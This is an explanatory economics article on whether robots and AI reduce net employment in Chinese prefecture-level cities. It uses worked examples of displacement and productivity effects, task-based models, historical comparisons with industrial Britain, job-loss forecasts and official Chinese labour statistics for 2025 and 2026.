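# Could automation destroy more jobs than productivity growth creates in Chinese cities, and what can policy do?

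## Robots, AI and city labour markets in China

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Measured by industrial robots, China automates more than any other country. Its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, well over half of the world's installations. Many of those factories are in cities that grew rich from manufacturing jobs, and many of the workers in those jobs moved there from elsewhere.

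Robots take over some of the work people do, but they also make goods cheaper to produce. Cheaper goods sell in larger numbers, which gives firms a reason to hire. Automation reduces employment in a Chinese city if the first effect is larger than the second, leaving the city with fewer jobs than it would have had without the machines. Year-on-year changes in employment don't measure this, because employment in a fast-growing city can rise every year while automation holds it below the level it would otherwise have reached. Employment can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a drop in export orders.

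### Three effects in one factory

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. For example, if a rice cooker factory employs 200 people, 40 of them welders, and buys robots that do the work of 30 welders, it needs 30 fewer people.

Each cooker now costs less to make. The owner cuts the price, and orders rise by 10%. The robots do the extra welding, but the other 170 jobs, from pressing the steel to packing the boxes, grow with output, so the factory needs 17 more people. This is the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and raises output and incomes. Part of that rise occurs outside the factory. The steel supplier gets bigger orders, and households that pay less for a cooker can spend the savings on something else, perhaps a meal at a local restaurant.

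Somebody also has to program the robots, check their welds and repair them. Say that takes five people. This is the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

Net labour demand is what remains when the three effects are added together. Inside this factory it is −30 + 17 + 5, or eight jobs fewer. Had orders risen by 20%, the productivity effect would have been 34 jobs and the factory would have ended up nine jobs ahead. The break-even point is a rise in orders of just under 15%. So the same robots, doing the same welding, can cut or add jobs depending on how far the price falls and how strongly buyers respond. (The general conditions for a negative sum need a formal model.)

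The arithmetic leaves out the factory's competitors. If the extra orders come from a competitor across town that has no robots, the competitor's layoffs may leave the city with fewer jobs even though the automating factory hires. If the competitor is in Vietnam, the city keeps the whole gain. Estimates for a factory, a city and a country can therefore differ and all be correct. The 17 new packers and five technicians are also not the same people as the 30 welders, so even if the net change in jobs were zero, a welder who couldn't move into either job could still be worse off.

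### What counts as a city, and who counts as jobless

Most research on this question compares prefecture-level cities, administrative units one step below the province that each cover a city and its surrounding counties. China has a little under 300 of them. *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?* (Ma, Yu and Zhang, 2025) treats each prefecture as one local labour market, a common choice because many people live and work in the same prefecture.

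Chinese prefecture-level cities are much larger and more rural than the English word "city" suggests. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) uses a household survey that covered 127 cities in 2010. The average city had 8.2 million residents, only 48% of them urban, with 41% of employment in farming and 15% in manufacturing. A welder who loses a job and returns to the family plot may therefore still be employed in the same city, and robots that severely disrupt one industrial district can have only a small effect on the statistics for the whole prefecture.

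Every Chinese citizen has a hukou, a household registration that ties many public services to a registered home. People with a local hukou have the easiest access to a city's state schools, subsidised housing and income support. Migrant workers, who work away from the place where their hukou is registered, often have to meet extra conditions or go without. Many smaller cities have relaxed their hukou rules over the past decade, but the largest remain hard to settle in. The 2020 census counted about 376 million people living away from their registered home, excluding moves within a single city.

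Hukou affects what people do after they lose a job. A local welder tends to stay and look for work, while a migrant welder with few local benefits and a child at school in another province has good reason to leave. When migrants leave, the city loses residents along with jobs, so its unemployment rate may hardly change.

China has had two official measures of unemployment, and they count these two welders differently. Registered unemployment covers people who have signed up as unemployed at a local employment office. For a long time the rules largely limited registration to people with a local urban hukou, and even now people who expect no benefit have little reason to register. Surveyed unemployment comes from interviews with a sample of households. It counts people as unemployed if they have no work, have looked for it in the past three months and could start within two weeks. The survey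 covers migrants who live in the city whatever their hukou, so it includes unemployed people who are missing from the register.

The survey also has limits. It counts anyone who did an hour of paid work in the week as employed. People who stop looking for work drop out of the labour force, and migrants who return to their villages drop out of the urban figures. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes the surveyed unemployment rate every month for the country and for 31 large cities as a group, so it is little help for comparing prefectures. Researchers who study robots city by city mostly look at employment and wages instead.

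### How far robots and AI have spread

Nearly all the robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that collects sales data from suppliers. It defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that does several physical tasks, such as welding or handling materials. This definition excludes conveyor belts and accounting software, so the figures cover only one part of automation.

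Chinese factories bought about 400 robots in 2000 and 15,000 in 2010, according to *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019). For 2016, Cheng and colleagues give 87,000 and Ma and colleagues give 96,500, both citing the International Federation of Robotics. The lower number matches the federation's *Robots China breaks historic records in automation* (2017), which presented it as preliminary, so a later revision probably explains the gap. By either figure, installations grew roughly sixfold from 2010 to 2016.

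They have almost quadrupled since. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to the latest count in the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The United States, in second place, installed about 38,500. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year through 2029, as Xinhua reported in *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). If that holds, Chinese factories would install about 430,000 to 520,000 robots in 2029.

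The stock of working robots is a better guide than new installations to how much work machines now do, because some new robots only replace worn-out ones. China's stock was about 340,000 in 2016, passed one million in 2021 and reached 2,027,190 in 2024, 43% of all the industrial robots in the world, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). The worker survey that Giuntella and colleagues analyse and the main sample of Ma and colleagues both end in 2016, so their results predate more than four in five of the robots at work in 2024.

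China has fewer robots relative to its manufacturing workforce than people thought until recently. The International Federation of Robotics had ranked it third in the world in 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In April 2026, the federation's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave a figure for 2024 of 166 per 10,000, which ranks China 22nd. The figure fell because China's statistics bureau had updated its labour market data, so the federation divided the same two million robots by a much larger number of workers (around 120 million, as the new figure implies). *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes a robotics specialist who welcomed the correction as better data. On the revised count, China is well behind Germany, at 449, and South Korea, at 1,220. The argument that China has already reached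 a rich country's robot density without mass unemployment therefore relies on the old figure.

Robots have also spread unevenly, which national averages do not show. Based on industry totals reported by Xinhua, electronics firms, carmakers and the metal and machinery industry took 72% of the robots installed in 2025, so a city's exposure depends heavily on what its factories make. In 2016 Cheng and colleagues surveyed 1,115 manufacturers in coastal Guangdong and inland Hubei and found that 8.6% had used robots in production the year before. The share was over 20% in Huizhou, a Guangdong city where electronics dominates, and zero in Qianjiang, a Hubei city of garment and leather firms.

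The sample averages about 43 firms per prefecture, so the Huizhou figure is rough, but the difference between the two cities is still clear. Province and industry together explained only 9% of the variation between firms in robot use. Larger firms and those with more capital per worker were much more likely to use robots. Two electronics cities could therefore differ a good deal in robot use if one had a few giant plants and the other had hundreds of workshops.

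The figures on AI are newer and cruder than those on robots. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about 3 million US dollars) had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). This excludes the smallest firms, which probably use AI less. Adoption could also mean anything from a camera that spots scratched phone cases to a system that plans the whole production line, so the share gives almost no idea of how many tasks have moved from workers to AI.

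### Why firms automate, and what a lost job means when workers are scarce

Rising wages make robots a better investment, because the owner pays for a robot mostly up front but pays a worker every year. A 200,000-yuan robot that replaces a worker who costs 50,000 yuan a year would pay for itself in four years, or in two if the wage doubled. Cheng and colleagues put real wage growth in China's urban workplaces at 10% a year from 2005 to 2016, which nearly triples pay over the period. By 2015 an hour of factory labour in China cost about $3.30, more than in Vietnam, Thailand or Malaysia. The population aged 15 to 64 grew by a peak of 17.7 million in 2003, then more slowly each year until it began to shrink in 2015. Robot purchases sped up over the same years.

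That timing alone is weak evidence, since much else changed in China between 2003 and 2015, but the firm survey supports the same conclusion. Among firms of similar size in the same industry and province, a wage bill one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher went with a robot adoption rate about 3 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 9%. The number of workers quitting was almost as strongly linked to adoption. When Cheng and colleagues considered all their factors together, the link with wages weakened and could have been due to chance, but the link with quitting held. Firms seem to have bought robots at least partly because they could not keep workers. These links come from a single year of data, so they cannot establish what caused what.

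State support also played a part. The central government set national targets for robot use, and provinces and cities offered subsidies. But only 15% of the robot-using firms in the survey said they had received a subsidy, which suggests that most had other reasons to buy robots.

When workers are scarce, the displacement effect need not put anyone out of work. If a factory buys a robot because nobody will take the welding job, demand for welders falls, but no welder loses a job. Even when the job is filled, normal turnover can make a layoff unnecessary. In the survey, workers who left by choice came to 31% of the workforce in a year. At that rate the rice cooker factory would lose 62 people a year without dismissing anyone, and it could cut its 30 welding jobs in about six months by not refilling posts, provided that some of the remaining welders were willing to move to other work.

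In 2016 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called it a misunderstanding that robots cause unemployment. It was defending a government programme to replace workers with robots in Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong. By the end of 2015, 1,262 firms had applied for the programme's funds, with 71,000 fewer jobs between them. The newspaper cited the deputy mayor, who said that the city had analysed employment seriously. It also reported that more than three quarters of the firms had kept or increased their headcount, and that other companies had immediately hired the few people who left. Cheng and colleagues quote the article to illustrate how officials reason. The newspaper may well be right about that period, when employers in the region were struggling to hire, but the article gives no independent count of where the people went.

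Automation can reduce job opportunities even when nobody is dismissed. If a factory does not refill posts, next year's arrivals from the countryside will not get them, and layoff records will not link the loss to a robot. Labour shortages also vary by type of work. The college-educated share of the Chinese labour force rose from 6.6% in 2005 to 18.1% in 2016, but in manufacturing it reached only 15.8%, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that factories have trouble attracting graduates. A robot on a welding line may be filling a post that nobody wanted. Software that drafts reports or answers customers does work that graduates apply for, so a shortage of factory workers does not protect their jobs.

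## When automation lowers the total demand for labour

The rice cooker factory lost eight jobs when its orders rose by 10% and gained nine when they rose by 20%. The effect on employment across a whole economy is harder to work out, because a welder who leaves one employer can join another, and a household that saves money on a cooker spends it elsewhere. Most economists who study this start from a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers from 2018 onwards. The model divides work into tasks, such as welding a seam or checking an invoice, and assigns each one to people or machines.

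### The wage bill

Suppose an economy makes its output by combining 100 equally important tasks. In the simplest version of the model, the tasks combine with unit elasticity, so if one task becomes 1% cheaper, producers use 1% more of it and their spending on it stays the same. Each task therefore accounts for 1% of all spending, whatever its price.

The spending on a task goes to whoever does it, either as wages or as a return to the owners of machines. If people do 50 of the 100 tasks, workers as a group receive 50% of the value of output. In general:

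wage bill = output × people's share of tasks

The wage bill, the total pay of all workers, measures the demand for labour when the number of workers is fixed. Automation affects it in two ways. Each task that moves to a machine reduces the share of tasks done by people, which is called the displacement effect. Firms automate a task when the machine is cheaper, so the same resources yield more output, which is called the productivity effect. Total demand for labour falls when people's share of tasks falls by a larger percentage than output rises.

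The rise in output depends on how many tasks switch and how much cheaper the machines are:

rise in output ≈ share of all tasks that switch × ln(cost with people ÷ cost with machines)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small savings it is close to the percentage saved.

### Moving two tasks in a hundred to machines

Suppose people's share of tasks falls from 50% to 48%, and machines do the newly automated tasks 20% more cheaply than people did. Assume for now that the number of workers and the stock of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) stay the same.

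- Displacement effect: ln(0.48 ÷ 0.50) = −4.1%
- Productivity effect: 0.02 × ln(1 ÷ 0.8) = +0.45%
- Net labour demand: about −3.6%

(Ordinary arithmetic makes the first figure −4.0%. Economists prefer logarithms here because the effects then add up.)

A 20% saving is a good reason for a firm to buy a machine, but the displacement effect is about nine times the productivity effect, because the saving applies to only 2% of the economy's spending while workers lose 4% of their former tasks. For labour demand to break even, output would have to rise by 4.1%, which would require machines that cost about one eighth as much as workers. The table repeats the calculation for other savings, and its last column shows the outcome after investors have had time to respond.

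| Saving on the switched tasks | Productivity effect | Net labour demand, capital fixed | Wages after capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.1% | −4.0% | +0.2% |
| 20% | +0.45% | −3.6% | +0.9% |
| 50% | +1.4% | −2.7% | +2.9% |
| 87% | +4.1% | 0 | +8.5% |

If the 200,000-yuan robot that replaced a worker paid 50,000 yuan a year lasts ten years, it costs 20,000 yuan a year before electricity, repairs and interest, so it saves at most 60%. If the wage doubled, the robot would save at most 80%, which is still too little for total labour demand to break even with capital fixed.

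The cost saving needed to keep automation from lowering total demand for labour also rises as people's share of tasks shrinks, because each percentage point lost is then a bigger part of what remains. For a small shift of tasks to machines, people must cost at least e^(1/share) times as much as machines, which is about 5 times when people do 60% of tasks, 7 times at 50% and 12 times at 40%.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion from similar theory. They prove that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If labour's share is above that level, further automation lowers the share but raises wages. They estimate that the share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and all eleven other industrialised countries they examine, and that its fall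 in the United States accounted for 16% of real wage growth there from 1954 to 2019.

In the simple model, their estimate implies that machines could take over more tasks at a small fraction of what people cost. The disagreement is therefore about how much automation saves on the tasks that switch from people to machines. The result also may not carry over to China, because when capital per worker is lower, machines are scarcer and more expensive relative to people, and the labour share that maximises wages is higher.

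### After capital has grown

The −3.6% figure assumes a fixed capital stock, so the machines that take over the switched tasks must be diverted from other work. Capital becomes scarcer and its return rises by about 4.4%, which gives investors a reason to build more. Suppose they keep building until the return falls to its original level.

Production now costs 0.45% less than before. Owners of capital earn no more per machine than they used to, so competition between firms passes the whole saving on to workers. Labour makes up 48% of costs, so wages rise by 0.45 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.9%. Workers still receive a smaller share of output, but output per worker is about 5% higher. Reaching this point takes roughly 9% more capital, and the first 7% only returns wages to their original level.

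*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes this outcome by modelling a small economy that rents capital at a world price, which domestic automation does not affect. A Chinese city is closer to that case than China as a whole, since a city can draw investment from the rest of the country. Workers may still miss part of the gain if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land in a crowded city, because its owners will take a share.

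The speed of automation matters because capital takes time to build. If 2% of tasks were automated over a decade, the capital stock would need to grow a little under one percentage point a year faster than otherwise. If 2% were automated every year, it would need to grow about nine points a year faster, and wages would fall further behind each year that investment fell short. China invests around 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share, so it should be able to close a given gap sooner than most countries.

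*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) expresses this race as a formula. In its model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a steady rate, and savers can expand the capital stock only so fast. One example is an economy where capital can grow by up to 6% a year and tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5).

Faster automation raises wage growth until automation reaches 3% a year, because capital is plentiful and the economy lacks uses for it. Beyond that rate, faster automation slows wage growth, from a peak of 6% a year to 4% when automation runs at 4%, and to 2% when it runs at 5%. When automation runs above 6%, wages stop growing and labour's share of income tends to zero.

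*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) simulates what happens if the capital never arrives. Wages rise at first because capital becomes more productive, but the displacement effect eventually cancels the whole gain as people are left with fewer and fewer tasks.

### So-so automation, buyers and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they are good enough to replace workers but not much better than them. The first row of the table is an example. A supermarket that installs self-checkout tills needs fewer cashiers, but customers now do the scanning and groceries cost almost the same. The displacement effect is as large as it would be for a far better machine, but almost no productivity effect offsets it.

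Subsidies can make this worse. If a robot costs as much as the worker it replaces, a firm has no reason to buy it unless a grant pays, say, a third of the price. The firm's saving then comes out of the public budget, so the economy produces no more than before and loses the welding job.

The same worry applies to AI if its productivity gains are small. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise US productivity by only 0.5 to 0.9% over a decade. With capital fixed, a gain of 0.9% would offset a fall in people's share of tasks from 50% to about 49.6%, but no larger fall. But Acemoglu based this estimate on the AI and adoption patterns of a few years ago. Today's systems can do much more, which raises both the possible savings and the number of tasks that could switch from people to machines.

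Within a single industry, the effect of automation on jobs depends largely on how buyers respond to a lower price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. The rice cooker factory needed just under 15% more orders to keep its headcount. If the robots let it cut the price by 10%, it would need an elasticity of about 1.5, and with only a 5% cut, it would need about 3. Fang and colleagues, citing the economist James Bessen, argue that AI's productivity gains likewise raise demand for labour only if the market for the product expands enough.

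Elasticity tends to be high when many households want a product but can't yet afford it. Once nearly every household has a rice cooker, a lower price sells few more. Exporters can also face elastic demand, because a cheaper cooker from one city can take sales from cookers made elsewhere. Part of one city's gain may then be another Chinese city's loss, which is one reason city results can't be added up to a national total.

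New tasks directly raise the other term in the wage bill, people's share. If they restore one of the two lost percentage points, that share ends at 49% and net labour demand falls by about 1.6% instead of 3.6%. If they restore both, labour demand rises by the productivity gain alone. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) lists engineers, telephone operators, machine technicians and software designers among the jobs that technology has created. In the model, however, new tasks need not appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

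Unit elasticity between tasks is a simplification. If tasks are harder to substitute for each other than it implies, automation can be better for workers. Suppose a shirt needs both cutting and sewing, and cutting becomes a hundred times cheaper. Every shirt still has to be sewn, so nearly all the factory's spending goes on sewing. If people do the sewing, their share of the income rises even though they have lost the cutting. Jones and Tonetti, who measure how much automation has contributed to US growth over the past 70 years, call tasks like sewing weak links.

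This protection depends on people keeping some task that machines can't do. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) splits the effect of AI on wages into a productivity effect and a displacement effect, whose relative size depends on how easily AI can replace labour. In its baseline, AI and labour complement each other, and wages rise although labour's share of income falls. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, the displacement effect outweighs the productivity effect and wages fall.

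If people keep no tasks, the formula gives a wage bill of zero. People could still find work, but only by matching the machine's price. If a robot welds a seam for half a yuan, a person who welds 20 seams an hour can earn at most 10 yuan an hour, and halving the robot's price per seam would halve that maximum. Output could be enormous, with almost all the income going to the owners of machines.

### Lower pay or lost jobs

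In the simple model, the number of workers is fixed and wages adjust until everyone has work, so a 3.6% fall in labour demand appears entirely as lower pay rather than job losses. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* makes the same assumption and points out that displacement in its model means tasks moving to capital, with no fall in headcounts.

At the opposite extreme, the wage cannot fall, perhaps because of a minimum wage or a contract. Employers then cut jobs until the remaining workers are worth their pay. In the worked example, employment would have to fall by about 7%, nearly twice the fall in labour demand, because each job cut also reduces output and therefore the demand for the remaining workers.

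Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers in a US local labour market lowered the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026).

Workers can also lose jobs when total demand for labour has not fallen, if the new work is in a place or an occupation they can't easily enter. *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China* (Niño Zarazúa and Wang, 2026) describes such barriers in China, where hukou and firm ownership divide the labour market into segments. State-owned firms often protect their employees from displacement, but rural migrants are much less likely to get jobs there and more likely to do the routine work that machines take over. Workers with the same skills can therefore face very different risks of losing their jobs to automation.

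Migrants who go back to farming lose income without adding to unemployment, so a study that measures only unemployment could miss much of the effect.

### Engels' pause

Economists often cite early industrial Britain as a case where workers waited decades to gain from new machines. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in an 1845 book.

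Allen's explanation resembles the worked example. New technology raised the demand for capital, but the savings to supply it came from profits and rents and took decades to accumulate. Meanwhile, the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and those profits paid for more investment. By the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up, and from then on wages grew in line with productivity. Allen's simulation of 1760 to 1913, using a model built on this mechanism, closely tracked both phases.

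Other historians put more weight on bad luck. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen suspects these events were incidental, since his model reproduces the pattern without them. That is not a strong argument, because a model can fit the data well and still omit an important cause.

He also rejects an explanation based on the work of the economist W. Arthur Lewis, in which a large surplus of farm workers holds down industrial wages until factories have absorbed it. Only 36% of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80% in the countries Lewis had in mind. Lewis's account fits China better, because about 70% of its workers were in farming in 1978. Surplus farm workers, rather than machines, could therefore have kept factory wages flat during China's early boom.

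*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes that workers as a group lost ground to capital. It uses Allen's earnings figures but newer estimates of GDP. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9%, while earnings adjusted for the cost of living rose by 27.1%. But earnings rose by 39.8% when adjusted for the prices of what the economy produced, which is the right comparison for labour's share of income.

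The two earnings figures differ because exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their pay on other things. Something similar could happen in a Chinese city that exports most of what it makes. If robots made its phones and cookers cheaper, much of the benefit would go to buyers abroad, while local workers would still pay the same rent.

Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%. Profits grew from 17.2% of income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but most of that gain came out of landowners' share. Crafts has better data on output, so his estimate of labour's share is probably closer to the truth. Wages are still disputed. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used records of workers hired by the year and concluded that earlier estimates, which rely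 on day wages, understate incomes in this period. In their series, real earnings rose by 35% between 1780 and 1840, which would make the pause even shorter or shallower.

Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is a poor precedent for a sudden labour-saving shock, since productivity grew too slowly. Output per unit of labour, capital and land combined grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, and steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Population growth had also tripled, to about 1.1% a year, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down by around a quarter, so any growth in real wages was a good result by comparison. If Crafts is right, Britain's experience does not show whether much faster automation would cause a long fall in labour demand.

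Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks or enough extra hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't press for a share of the gains. The simple task model leaves out workers' bargaining power because it assumes that competition sets pay. Acemoglu and Johnson also note that the economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to help workers but later changed his mind, probably because of what happened in the textile industry.

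Some workers clearly lost badly. When machines took over spinning, cheap yarn created a boom for handloom weavers, whose number in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom took over weaving as well, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. According to figures Crafts cites, their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) attributes the collapse to the power loom. But there were still 240,000 handloom weavers 15 years after pay peaked, so crowding probably pushed wages down as well.

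Meanwhile, new tasks appeared. Lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, a sign of growing demand for work that machines could not do. Labour's share of income could hold steady because other workers' gains offset the weavers' losses.

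## Forecasts of job losses and the national record so far

Some of the most widely repeated forecasts put more than three quarters of China's jobs at risk from automation, but they cover only the displacement effect, meaning the jobs that machines could take over.

### A probability for every job

Most of these figures go back to Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who in 2013 estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations. They asked experts to judge 70 of the occupations and used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest. To get a figure for a city, researchers weight each probability by the share of the city's workers in that occupation and add up the results:

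expected job impact = sum over all occupations of (probability of automation × share of workers)

Suppose half of a city's workers are farmers, whose jobs have a 90% probability of automation, 30% assemble electronics (80%), and 20% are teachers (5%). Weighting each probability by the group's share of workers gives a figure for the city of 45 + 24 + 1 = 70%.

In *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, Frank, Sun and colleagues (2017) used Frey and Osborne's estimates to calculate the share of jobs at risk in 380 American urban areas, and got figures between one half and three quarters. The share was about 3 percentage points lower in a city ten times larger, because large cities employ more managers and technical specialists, while small ones rely more on jobs such as cashier. The pattern was weaker but still present when they used estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich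 countries, which had put only 9% of American jobs at risk, against Frey and Osborne's 47%. The ranking of cities is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Impacts on China's Polarized Job Market*, applied the formula to China. Three paid students matched 413 Chinese occupations to American ones with similar descriptions. The researchers generally kept the matches that at least two students had chosen and averaged the American probabilities. They took each city's mix of occupations from the 2010 census, but only 102 cities had made detailed enough data available.

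The average for the 102 cities was 79%. The figure was 64% in Beijing, 67% in Shanghai, 72% in Shenzhen and 83% in Nanyang, a large farming city. City size alone explained little, unlike in America. Larger cities had lower figures among the 20 with the most elite universities and high-speed trains, but higher figures among the other 82, because many had specialised in farming, mining or manufacturing.

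Chen and colleagues describe the 79% as the share of jobs at high risk, but their formula gives an average probability of automation. Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of jobs with a probability above 70%. If every job in a city had a 69% probability, the formula would give 69%, but no job there would be at high risk by Frey and Osborne's threshold.

Nanyang's 83% figure depends heavily on the American probabilities. In the census data, 79% of the city's workers were in farming and related work, so the figure mostly reflects a judgement about American farm jobs, applied to people working small Chinese plots.

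The formula has no term for new jobs, so Frank and colleagues call their result an upper bound on unemployment from technology. They give the example of cash machines, which should have reduced the number of American bank tellers. Instead, the machines made branches cheaper to open, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. The formula also ignores price. If a machine could pick Nanyang's crops, the formula would count all the jobs it could replace, even if it cost ten times as much as a farmer.

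### Forecasts that add prices and new jobs

*How and when will AI impact the economy* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the investment bank CICC and the International Labour Organization (ILO), takes account of the price of AI. It divides all work into 16 basic tasks, such as lifting, reading and persuading. CICC's analysts estimated how much working time each task takes in 19 Chinese industries, and the team projected the effective price of using AI for an hour's worth of each task up to 2050. In their projections, a task moves to AI in an industry once AI is cheaper than the people who do it there.

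Low pay therefore delays automation. Machines take over lifting in mining in 2025 but in farming only in 2029, and light manufacturing automates nothing until 2030. By 2050 machines do 93% of farm work but only 17.5% of the work in hotels and restaurants. Demand for workers grows in tasks that remain expensive for AI to do, such as planning, sales, management and care.

Some of these dates are already wrong. The steps in the forecast imply that AI would take over routine reading and writing in finance and information services only around 2035, but language models can already do much of this work cheaply. Peng and colleagues based the cost of physical tasks mainly on humanoid robots, which sort parcels in postal centres only on a small scale, according to Chan and Fu (2026) in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*. So in the near term, office work is probably more exposed than the brief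 suggests, and heavy work less so.

The accounting firm PwC published a forecast with an explicit count of new jobs. PwC's *AI and related technologies could create around 90 million more jobs* (2018) puts displacement in China at 26% of existing jobs by 2037 and job creation at 38%, a net gain of 12%. In millions of jobs:

| Sector | Displaced | Created | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 72 | 169 | +97 |
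| Construction | 15 | 29 | +14 |
| Industry | 59 | 63 | +4 |
| Agriculture | 57 | 35 | −22 |
| Total | 204 | 297 | +93 |

PwC estimated job losses by studying the tasks in over 200,000 jobs in 29 OECD countries and adjusting the results for China. It judged that machines could take over almost 40% of Chinese jobs, then cut this to 26% because cost, law and habit slow adoption. To estimate job gains, it assumed that AI and related technologies would make China's GDP 20% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. It extended that gain to 2037 and converted it into jobs, on the reasoning that richer households buy more. PwC's chief UK economist, John Hawksworth, said most of the new jobs would have nothing directly to do with AI.

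The 38% is therefore an estimate of the productivity effect, and its accuracy depends on the 20% GDP gain. If job creation is proportional to the GDP gain, the net effect on jobs reaches zero at a gain of about 14%, which is also PwC's estimate of the average gain worldwide. PwC expected a smaller boost for Britain and forecast about 7 million jobs displaced there and a similar number created, according to an article for the World Economic Forum (2018).

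PwC's projected gain of 93 million jobs is also hard to take literally. Its percentages imply that about 780 million people had jobs in 2017, so the gain would bring employment to over 870 million. At the end of 2025 China had 869 million people aged 15 to 59, according to the National Bureau of Statistics, and that number is shrinking. If PwC is right about demand, much of the effect would have to be higher wages.

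### The official figures for 2025 and 2026

The headline statistics so far show no wave of job losses. Surveyed urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in 2025, and the country added 12.67 million new urban jobs, as Li (2026) reports in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*. Unemployment again averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026 and was 5.1% in October, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall in October* (2026). The government's 2026 target is around 5.5%.

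The count of new urban jobs is a poor measure of net job growth because layoffs do not reduce it. The National Bureau of Statistics defines it as the number of people newly employed in towns and cities minus natural attrition, such as retirements and deaths. If a factory dismisses a welder in March and a courier firm hires him in June, the count can rise by one even though he has only replaced the job he lost.

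China's GDP grew by 5.0% in 2025 and output per worker by 6.1%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' annual communiqué, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). These figures imply that total employment fell by about 1%, or some 7.5 million people. The English edition, *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*, puts employment at 725.04 million at the end of the year. The working-age population is also shrinking by millions a year, so the fall in employment does not by itself show a shortage of jobs.

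The secondary sector, which covers manufacturing, mining, utilities and construction, lost the most jobs. Its employment fell by 6.99 million in 2025 to 205.76 million, according to official data in TrendForce's *China: Employed Persons - Secondary Industry*. In the national economic census, which uses a narrower count, the sector's employment fell by 8.26 million from 2018 to 2023, while services gained 54 million (Beijing Review, 2025). Part of the 2025 drop reflects the property slump, since construction employs many people and uses few robots.

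For factories alone, the most recent evidence is a monthly survey of purchasing managers. Its employment index is below 50 when more firms cut staff than add them. The index was 48.1 in December 2024 and 48.2 a year later, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Purchasing Managers' Index for December 2025*. In November 2026 it was 48.3, according to the bureau's *2026年11月中国采购经理指数运行情况* (2026). The index measures how widespread the cuts are but not how large. Even so, manufacturing value added at larger firms rose by 6.4% in 2025, as Xinhua reports in *China's industrial output up 5.9 pct in 2025* (2026).

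Unemployment is much higher among the young. In October 2026 it was 17.2% for people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The figure for the youngest group excludes students.

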